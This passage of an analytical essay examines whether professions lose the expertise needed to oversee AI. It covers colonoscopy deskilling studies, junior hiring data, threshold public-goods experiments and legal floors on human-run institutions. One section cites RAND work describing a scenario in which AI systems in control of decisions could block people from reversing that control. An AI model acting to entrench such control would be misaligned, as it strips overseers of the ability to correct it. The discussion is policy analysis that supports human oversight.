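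The recoveries also drew on people who had kept working. The American government had continued to design submarines, so Electric Boat had experienced people to lend. The NNSA turned to other laboratories and private companies, and the FAA relied on the controllers who had not gone on strike. This is encouraging for partial restraint, because a minority that keeps a skill can help restore it elsewhere. But if AI takes over a task in every country at about the same time, there might be no equivalent of Electric Boat to help.

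In all three rebuilding efforts, a government also needed the result and could pay for it. A profession whose customers are content with AI might be just as able to recover, but nobody would fund the attempt. Recovering the skills of breech birth and open surgery depends on hospital managers who have cheaper priorities, and neither has had a recovery on the scale of the controllers'.

These cases are a biased sample of lost skills. Auditors investigate a submarine that is five years late, but a skill that lapses and returns without trouble leaves few records, so recovery is probably easier in most cases than the table suggests. The sample is also biased the other way, because a skill that vanished completely and that nobody tried to restore produces no official inquiry either. A better test would list all the skills a profession had largely given up by some date, such as the operations surgeons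 rarely performed by 2000, and follow each one whatever happened. The Danish hernia figures are a small step in that direction, since they cover departments across the whole country, not only those that got into difficulty.

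## Measurements of professions that now use AI

In the case histories, professions lost skills through new techniques, dismissals and budget cuts. Doctors and programmers now use AI every day, and researchers have begun to measure how well they work without it and how many newcomers join their professions. No dataset yet shows a collapse threshold in any profession that uses AI.

### Unaided skill in colonoscopy

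The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software ran only on some days, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. The paper compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

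The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors probably missed mostly less advanced ones.

However, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors hurried, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

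Detection on the days with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the rate before the software arrived, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could lower detection both with and without AI, so these results don't settle the cause.

Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for American gastroenterologists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She adds that the doctors' detection rates were below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates.

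Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI software was off. People who lost access to AI in an experiment by Liu and colleagues similarly put in less effort. The doctors' loss of motivation and focus might reverse quickly.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The detection rate was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across, so it is not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

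| Study | Doctors | When the researchers measured unaided work again | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Between days with AI | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After removing the AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After removing the AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

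Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly 23 per cent, a fall, to 31 per cent, a rise, so it doesn't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The seven also had well over a year to gain experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

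Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may disappear after they stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided skill during the period when they used the software. The results therefore can't distinguish doctors who lost skill and regained it from doctors who never lost any.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and measured their unaided work. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, which discusses more than 4,700 of their examinations, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of extra experience may also have raised detection.

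Trainees may benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned endoscopy with AI scored better on quality measures in their later independent work, but the study covered only six doctors.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore weak, and the evidence for a temporary one comes from a single study with a serious confounder. Unaided detection is also only part of oversight, because a doctor can keep the skill to work alone and still fail to catch the software's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and others in which doctors trained to use AI still followed its mistakes.

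### Jobs for young workers

Evidence on newcomers comes mainly from employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026, and found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

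In the November 2025 edition, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative decline at 16 per cent and found it concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them. Using data up to April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that this gap was widening by roughly half a percentage point a month.

This reveals little about a threshold, as a rough calculation shows. If 19 per cent fewer young workers means 19 per cent fewer newcomers learning the profession, the human-run share in the worked model of a self-training profession is 81 per cent. With the default value of k = 0.25, the profession would settle at 78 per cent of its old size, far above its tipping point. If the gap grew by half a point a month, it would take more than five more years to reach the critical level. With k = 0.5, the critical share is 80 per cent. The profession would settle at 59 per cent of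 its old size, and losing another 2 points of human-run share would start its decline to extinction.

The same 19 per cent gap is therefore consistent with either a modest decline or a profession close to collapse, and nobody has measured k. The number of jobs is also only a rough measure of training, because some of the exposed jobs never led to expertise and some young people who still have jobs may be learning less in them.

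### Whether remote work explains the gap

AI may not be the main cause of the gap. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They note that the jobs most exposed to generative AI are largely jobs that people can do from home, and that those jobs also changed after the pandemic.

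When Lambert and Schindler analyzed exposure to AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also favours their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. In a study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work and no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

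Brynjolfsson disagrees, telling Fortune that the pattern persists after separating out the effects of remote work and removing the whole technology sector. The steady widening into 2026 also seems easier to explain by AI, which keeps improving, than by the move to remote work, which mostly happened years earlier. But employers may take years to adjust to remote work. When two causes overlap this much, a joint estimate tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately, so the small AI effect that Lambert and Schindler found doesn't prove that AI had none.

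Both causes could be contributing. Forked Lightning argues that remote work made junior office jobs easier to hand over to AI by breaking them into routine tasks that people exchange through computers.

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. The number of junior staff fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not, mostly because adopters stopped recruiting them and not because of layoffs, while the number of senior staff barely changed. But adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, such as how much of their work is remote.

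A profession that trains too few people will run short of experts whatever the cause. But if remote work is the main cause, limiting delegation to AI would not bring the junior posts back.

### Junior software engineers in South Korea

Payroll data can't show whether the juniors who are hired still learn the job. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six experienced software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates about to enter the field. They chose South Korea because it has adopted AI unusually fast. They cite figures showing that job advertisements in its IT sector fell by 43 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4 per cent of them were for entry-level posts.

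Most of the experienced engineers said that AI let them do the routine work they used to give to juniors. One startup founder had let many juniors go and saw no effect on productivity. He recognised that he could judge the AI's output only because of his long experience, which the next generation would not have.

An engineer at a large company gave a different account. He could now do most of the juniors' work himself, but they still did much the same tasks and learned much the same things, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work from the pressure for efficiency. If so, a company could adopt AI widely and still count toward the human-run share.

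Many students felt they had no choice about using AI. One had tried to do assignments alone but gave up because everyone else was getting nearly perfect scores with ChatGPT. He had taken two similar courses, one that allowed AI for assignments and one that didn't. He got the same grade in both but felt he had learned much more without AI.

His account supports an assumption of Park and colleagues' model, in which people delegate more when their peers do. Where teachers grade students against one another, each student who starts using AI puts those who don't at a greater disadvantage. That could produce a tipping point within a class, as in Granovetter's model of riots. A teacher could remove the tipping point by grading work done without AI, because other students would then gain no advantage from using it.

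The interviews illustrate how training can disappear, but not how often it does. Yu and Moon recruited all 14 people through their own networks, and the students described university courses, not jobs.

### Shared knowledge on Stack Overflow

Public forums offer a faster measure of shared knowledge than employment records. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared the early fall in Stack Overflow activity with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their activity by similar amounts.

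A forum can shrink by a quarter in six months without crossing a threshold. People can switch from a forum to a chatbot in an afternoon, so a decline in proportion to rapid AI adoption would also be rapid. A better sign of a threshold would be a forum that kept shrinking after its users had stopped moving to AI, because fewer answers attracted fewer questions and fewer questions attracted fewer experts.

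The decline also does not mean that fewer people can answer the questions, because programmers who stop posting keep their skills, at least for a while.

### Minimum caseloads and class sizes

Some professions also require a minimum amount of practice, which could turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. In the United States, for example, federal rules require doctors who interpret mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to read at least 960 every two years. AI can reduce the number available to them. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

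Suppose a screening programme has 80 doctors who share 96,000 readings every two years, or 1,200 each. If AI cuts the readings by 44 per cent, each doctor has 672, and all 80 fall below the American minimum at once. If the programme instead gives all the remaining readings to 56 of them, the number of qualified doctors falls by 30 per cent rather than 100 per cent. A minimum caseload therefore makes the number of qualified doctors collapse only if nobody reallocates the readings.

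Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the number of colonoscopies a trainee needs for adequate detection at 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. If a hospital used AI in half its examinations and counted only the unaided ones, a trainee would need twice as long to reach these numbers. The trainee could still reach them unless a time limit made that impossible.

Class sizes work differently, because students can't always move to another programme. For example, ten university translation programmes might have 12, 14, 16 and so on up to 30 students, 210 in all, under a rule that closes any programme with fewer than 10.

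| Students who still want to enrol | Enrolment if students from closed programmes move | Enrolment if they give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 210 | 210 |
| 50% | 105 | 75 |
| 40% | 84 | 34 |
| 33% | 69 | 0 |

If students can move to another university, the remaining programmes fill up and enrolment follows demand. If they can't, every programme closes by the time demand has fallen by two thirds, even though 69 people still want to study. A country could prevent this by merging programmes before they become too small.

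A limit on the number of trainees per supervisor is less dangerous than a rule that a department must have a minimum number of supervisors to train anyone. Radiology training in Britain takes nearly six years, so a radiologist who supervised one trainee at a time for thirty years could train five. A profession under such a limit could therefore regrow from a few supervisors. If departments need a minimum number of supervisors, however, every department could fall below it while the profession as a whole still had plenty of teachers.

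British radiology is not close to a collapse threshold. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 30 per cent shortfall of radiologists, which forecasters expect to reach 40 per cent by 2028. But hospitals want to hire more radiologists than they can find, and the prospect of AI has not yet deterred so many young doctors that training posts go unfilled.

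### Telling a cliff from a slope

The colonoscopy studies compare skill before and after AI was introduced, so they can't show whether skill falls steadily as AI use increases or drops sharply past a threshold. The Polish centres used AI in about half of their examinations after its introduction. To distinguish the two patterns, researchers would have to assign clinics to use AI on different shares of their days, such as a quarter, half, three quarters or all, and test unaided skill at each level.

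Even this would reveal only a threshold in individual skill. To find one for a whole profession, researchers would need to compare outcomes between countries or professions that have different shares of human-run work and don't hire from one another. The firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study can recruit from one another, so they don't meet this condition.

Researchers could also measure teaching directly, since the threshold in the worked model depends on how fast teaching falls when experts are few. The table shows how many newcomers each remaining expert trains in the two versions of the model, with every training post open and k = 0.25. A value of 1 means that each expert trains as many newcomers as in a full profession.

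| Experts remaining | Version with a collapse threshold | Version without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The two versions are almost identical until half the experts have gone, so data from adequately staffed hospitals can't show which is right. Researchers would have to count the trainees per remaining expert in specialties or regions that have lost most of their experts.

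Another test would be whether doctors regain their skills after AI is withdrawn. The best design would combine the Polish and Norwegian ones, testing doctors without AI during the period when they use it and repeatedly after it is withdrawn. If doctors who had lost a little skill recovered but those who had lost a lot did not, that would suggest a threshold.

Ecologists also look for early-warning signs of a tipping point. As a system approaches one, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, and its fluctuations grow because each shock lasts longer. The worked model lets us calculate how useful these signs would be for a profession. The next table shows how many years the stock of experts takes to recover half of a small loss.

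| Human-run share | Newcomers depend only on posts | Teachers needed, collapse threshold at 47% | Teachers needed, no sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 24 | 26 |
| 60% | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| 50% | 21 | 62 | 35 |
| 30% | 21 | No recovery | 62 |

Recovery slows from 24 years to 62 near the threshold, but it slows to the same 62 years in the version without a sudden collapse, where the stock declines smoothly toward zero. Slower recovery therefore shows that newcomers depend on existing experts, but it does not show that a sudden collapse is near. Larger fluctuations do not show this either. With shocks of constant size, the variance of the stock grows 2.6-fold by the time the share reaches 50 per cent in the version with a threshold, and 2.4-fold by 30 per cent in the version without one.

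Ordinary changes can also produce false alarms. If careers lengthened from thirty to forty years, recovery in the version that depends only on posts would take 28 years instead of 21, even though that version has no threshold. Larger swings in migration or hospital budgets would increase the variance even if the profession were stable.

The signs would also arrive too late, because regulators cannot wait 62 years to see whether a profession recovers. They could instead track measures that change within months, such as applicants per training post, hours of teaching or unaided detection rates. These figures are noisy. Each Polish centre did about 200 unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and with a true detection rate of 28 per cent, chance alone would typically move a centre's result by about 3 percentage points. A regulator would need data from many centres to detect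 growing fluctuations, and would still have to rule out a change in the mix of patients like the one that followed the suspension of screening in Poland.

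## Keeping enough institutions human-run when the threshold is unknown

If a profession has a collapse threshold, its institutions will probably have to decide how much work to keep human-run before anyone knows how much is enough. Economists study this kind of decision with the threshold public goods game, in which players choose whether to contribute to a good that is provided only if contributions reach a certain level, and those who contribute nothing still share in the benefit.

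### An example with 100 hospitals

Suppose a country has 100 hospitals, and each values the survival of the radiology profession's oversight capacity at 30 and saves 1 by delegating its scan reading to AI.

If capacity falls in proportion to delegation, with no threshold, each human-run hospital preserves one hundredth of the capacity, which is worth 0.3 to that hospital. By delegating, it gives up 0.3 and saves 1, so it delegates whatever the others do. When all 100 hospitals delegate, each saves 1 and loses 30. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

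Suppose everyone knows that the capacity survives if at least 50 hospitals stay human-run and disappears otherwise. If exactly 50 do, any of them that delegates will lose 30 to save 1, so none has a reason to delegate. The other 50 have no reason to become human-run, because the capacity is already safe. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such cases nature herself enforces the agreement.

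But it is also stable for all 100 hospitals to delegate, because one that returns to unaided work loses 1 and achieves nothing unless 49 others do the same. If exactly 50 work unaided, there is no reserve, so a single closure could cause the collapse. Every hospital would also prefer to be among the 50 that delegate, since those avoid the loss and still benefit from the capacity the others preserve. Nothing in the game determines which hospitals get to delegate.

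Next, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 31 to 70. With 70 human-run hospitals, the capacity is certain to survive. If one leaves, it raises the risk of collapse by 1 in 40, so its own expected loss is 30/40 = 0.75, less than the 1 it saves. The same holds for each later departure until only 30 remain. Collapse is then certain, so the remaining hospitals have no reason to stay human-run and they leave too. Each departure between 70 and 30 creates an expected loss of 75 across the 100 hospitals, but the hospital that leaves bears only 0.75 of it.

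If the threshold lies between 46 and 55, a hospital that leaves the human-run group loses 30/10 = 3, so hospitals stay. A group of more than 45 will grow to 55, because each hospital that joins gains 3 and gives up 1, while a smaller group will shrink as its members leave.

| Possible thresholds | Cost of leaving | Result if 70 hospitals start out human-run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 exactly | 30 | Settles at 50 |
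| 46 to 55 | 3 | Settles at 55 |
| 31 to 70 | 0.75 | Unravels |
| 20 to 80 | 0.49 | Unravels |

In general, restraint holds only if the number of equally likely thresholds is less than the value of the capacity divided by the saving, which is 30 here. The last row is the most relevant to real professions, because in the worked model of a profession that trains its own successors, the critical share ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured.

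These figures assume that the loss is immediate. If the collapse were thirty years away and hospitals discounted future losses by 5 per cent a year, the loss of 30 would count as only 6.9 today. The expected loss from leaving would then be 0.69 even with a threshold between 46 and 55, so restraint would fail in that case too. A known threshold would still deter a hospital from leaving, but less strongly, since a slow decline lets it delegate now and hope that another hospital takes its place in time.

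Ownership also matters, because an organisation that runs several hospitals bears more of the loss from delegating. With a threshold between 31 and 70, an organisation that runs two hospitals loses 0.75 at each when it delegates at one, or 1.5 in all, so it has a reason to hold back. A national health service that runs all 100 would lose 75. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters such as China and the United States. If their restraint is necessary to avoid a catastrophe, it can be in their own interest, provided they expect enough others to join them.

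### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether groups reach a known target. In each group, six players started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended with less than €120, the players risked losing all the money they had kept. When the probability of this loss was 90 per cent, half the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. When it was 50 or 10 per cent, groups generally failed.

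The payoffs explain much of this. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. The target was therefore clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk. Hospitals that doubt whether a shortage of experts would hurt them might fall below a threshold even if they knew where it was.

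Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, everyone lost €15. With a threshold of 150, a student who bought 15 chips in a group that reached it finished with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

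When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised, which shows that a group aiming exactly at the threshold has little room for a member to fall short. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could vary between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, the average group pledged about 158 chips but bought only 77, and nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the location of the threshold therefore undermined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

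Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how narrow the threshold's range must be for people to cooperate. A student who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95, because contributing it would have returned €0.05. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, withholding the chip raises the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average. If it lies between 140 and 160, the average cost is €0.75, so the theory predicts cooperation only for the narrower range.

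| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those 20 groups and are not independent.

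Cooperation did not fall to zero, although the theory predicts it should. With the widest range, most students bought either no chips or just the ten cheap ones. Institutions might likewise keep up cheap forms of practice, such as an occasional simulator session, and give up the expensive ones.

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single decision, whereas hospitals can watch one another for years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game based on Milinski's. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. The groups that didn't know the exact threshold still paid in $101 on average, although the theory predicts about $11 from self-interested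 players. Repeated play therefore seems to produce more restraint than the 100-hospital example suggests, but not reliably.

Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Learning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not improve their chances. Learning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the chance of success to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups per condition, the difference from 42 per cent could be due to luck. Only two of those ten groups paid in the $132, or $22 a person, that would have removed the risk. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. If a regulator announced that a profession needs somewhere between 40 and 50 per cent of its hospitals to stay human-run, hospitals might well aim for 45.

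Real institutions know even less than these players, who knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* that groups did worst when they didn't know the probabilities either, as is true of any profession wondering about its own collapse threshold. They also found that early and credible commitments helped groups cope. A few large hospitals that publicly bound themselves to train juniors on unaided work might therefore achieve more than if they did so quietly.

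Vague warnings may still have some value. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

### How far the results carry over to firms and states

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students in the 2012 experiment that it was about climate change, so the results don't depend on anyone's views about the climate. The results should apply to other shared thresholds with the same payoffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg mention fisheries and antibiotic resistance. But the experiment doesn't show whether delegating work to AI has the same payoffs.

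The games had six or ten players with identical interests, who saw everyone's exact contribution and received their money the same day. A hospital can't easily see how many others still train newcomers properly, because two hospitals may own the same software and differ only in whether juniors read scans before or after seeing its answer. Hospitals therefore have less reason to trust one another's restraint.

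The games also leave out the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A student who kept their money did not make it harder for the others to pay, but a firm that delegates can take customers from a firm that doesn't. In the 100-hospital example with a threshold between 46 and 55, restraint would break down if competition from delegating hospitals raised its cost from 1 to more than 3. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much restraint firms in competitive markets would show, and fit public hospitals and universities better.

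States are closer to the players in the games because there are few of them and each can affect the result. They can also change the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it gains by staying out, it wants to join, as long as it expects others to join.

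A government could do something similar with a charge on institutions that delegate. With a threshold between 31 and 70, leaving costs 0.75, so a charge of 0.3 raises the cost to 1.05 and a group of 70 human-run hospitals no longer has a reason to break up. The same charge would not start such a group, because if everyone already delegates, a hospital that returns to unaided work pays 1 and avoids only the 0.3. A charge above 1 would make unaided work worthwhile whatever the others do. Enforcement would be harder than under the Montreal Protocol, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of chemicals more easily than a regulator can tell how a trainee reads scans.

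### Human participation thresholds and practice quotas

A government can also require restraint directly by setting a legal floor. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one version in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

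For example, suppose a hospital committee of five decides by majority. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If an AI system takes one of the five seats, four of the ten coalitions consist only of people. If AI systems take two seats, only one all-human coalition remains. If they take three, people can no longer decide without an AI system, and the three systems can decide on their own. Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so the change appears only in who those members are.

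In the model, people can lose power when they lose seats, when AI systems gain seats, or when an AI system controls the agenda by determining which options people see. Software that passes only suspicious scans to a radiologist would control the agenda without casting a vote. In the end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux writes that people might be unable to reverse this because the AI systems in control would have to agree, removing them would be costly and complex, and people might no longer have the skills to take over.

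Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic governance, the military and critical infrastructure. These "human participation thresholds" are standards that a government would choose, not collapse thresholds, and the model doesn't predict how people's skills change when they lose their seats. A committee could meet a requirement for a human majority even if its human members accepted every AI recommendation.

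Another of their recommendations, closer to oversight capacity, is that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A hospital could test this by switching its software off for a day and comparing the results with earlier ones. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess what a new AI model does to human decision-making. Among other trends, Boudreaux would watch how often people override AI recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because overrides become rarer both when the AI improves and when the people checking it get worse.

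A compulsory practice quota would require every institution to do a fixed part of its work without AI. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, skill rose smoothly with the size of such a quota. A quota costs competitors about the same, so none gains by being the one that delegates. However, it divides practice among all institutions, and hospitals that perform an operation only a few times a year may not keep the skill. Requiring a minimum number of human-run institutions concentrates practice, but someone has to decide which institutions bear the cost. In the example, paying 70 hospitals 1 each to stay human-run would cost 0.7 per hospital if all 100 shared the bill, for a capacity that each values at 30.

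### Where to set a legal floor

A legal floor preserves some capacity if the loss is gradual and may prevent a collapse if there is a threshold, but its benefit can differ greatly between the two cases. The table uses the 100-hospital example with a threshold equally likely to be any number from 31 to 70.

| Hospitals required to stay human-run | Capacity preserved if the loss is gradual | Chance that capacity survives if there is a threshold |
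|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 70% | 100% |
| 90 | 90% | 100% |

If capacity is lost gradually, a low floor preserves a little of it, and each extra human-run hospital is worth 30 to the 100 hospitals together. A regulator should then raise the floor until the next hospital would save more than 30 by delegating. If each hospital saved only 1, all 100 would stay human-run, but in practice some would save far more than others.

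If there is a threshold, all the spending on a floor of 30 hospitals is wasted. Between 31 and 70, each extra hospital is worth 75, so it makes sense to include even hospitals where unaided work is expensive, as long as the whole floor costs less than the 3,000 that the capacity is worth. Above 70, extra hospitals add only a safety margin, but some margin would be sensible because, in the worked model, a profession close to its threshold can collapse after a sudden loss of experts that a larger one would survive.

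A regulator who doesn't know whether oversight capacity would decline gradually or collapse has a difficult choice, because a modest floor on the number of human-run institutions is a reasonable compromise in the first case but may be useless in the second. One argument for a higher floor is that a government can lower it later if the fear of collapse proves wrong, but may be unable to rebuild a profession that has collapsed. This argument is weaker for professions that can recover by drawing many people from outside.

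A legal minimum number of human-run hospitals may also lead others to stay human-run voluntarily. If the threshold is somewhere between 46 and 55, a minimum of 45 would not be enough by itself to save the profession, but it would give ten more hospitals a reason to stay human-run. If the threshold could be anywhere from 31 to 70, no hospital gains by volunteering, so the law would have to require as many human-run hospitals as the profession needs.

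### The case against floors

A floor can harm the people the institutions serve. In the Swedish trial MASAI, AI support raised detection by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If that difference held elsewhere, a floor that kept 100,000 women a year in unaided screening would mean missing about 140 cancers a year that AI support would have found. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by having a doctor read each scan unaided and then running the software before giving the patient the result. That would keep doctors in practice but lose much of the time AI saves them, a serious problem in countries already short of radiologists.

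Institutions may also comply only on paper. A hospital can keep a doctor's signature on every report while the doctor merely approves what the software wrote. A minimum caseload would have the same weakness if it counted readings made with the software's marks already on the screen. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him. A hospital could enforce that order by having its software withhold its answer until the doctor has recorded one. Regulators could also test doctors' unaided skill instead of counting how many cases they approved. Testing costs more, but it would be hard to pass without the skill.

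A floor may also protect skills that no longer matter. If a 1990 rule had required every hospital to maintain its rate of open aortic operations, many patients would have had major surgery when a less invasive repair was available. Professional bodies would have an interest in keeping such rules, which guarantee work for their members.

People may keep a useful skill without being able to oversee AI systems. If AI systems surpass radiologists as far as chess programs have surpassed grandmasters, a floor would supply people for emergency cover but few who could check the software. Emergency cover may need far fewer people than routine checking, so a government would have to decide which purpose the floor serves before setting its level. It could also give the floor an expiry date and renew it only if tests show that unaided experts still find errors that the AI systems and their other checks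 miss. The tests would have to include rare and unusual cases, because experts are most likely to be needed for those and an average score would hide their value there.
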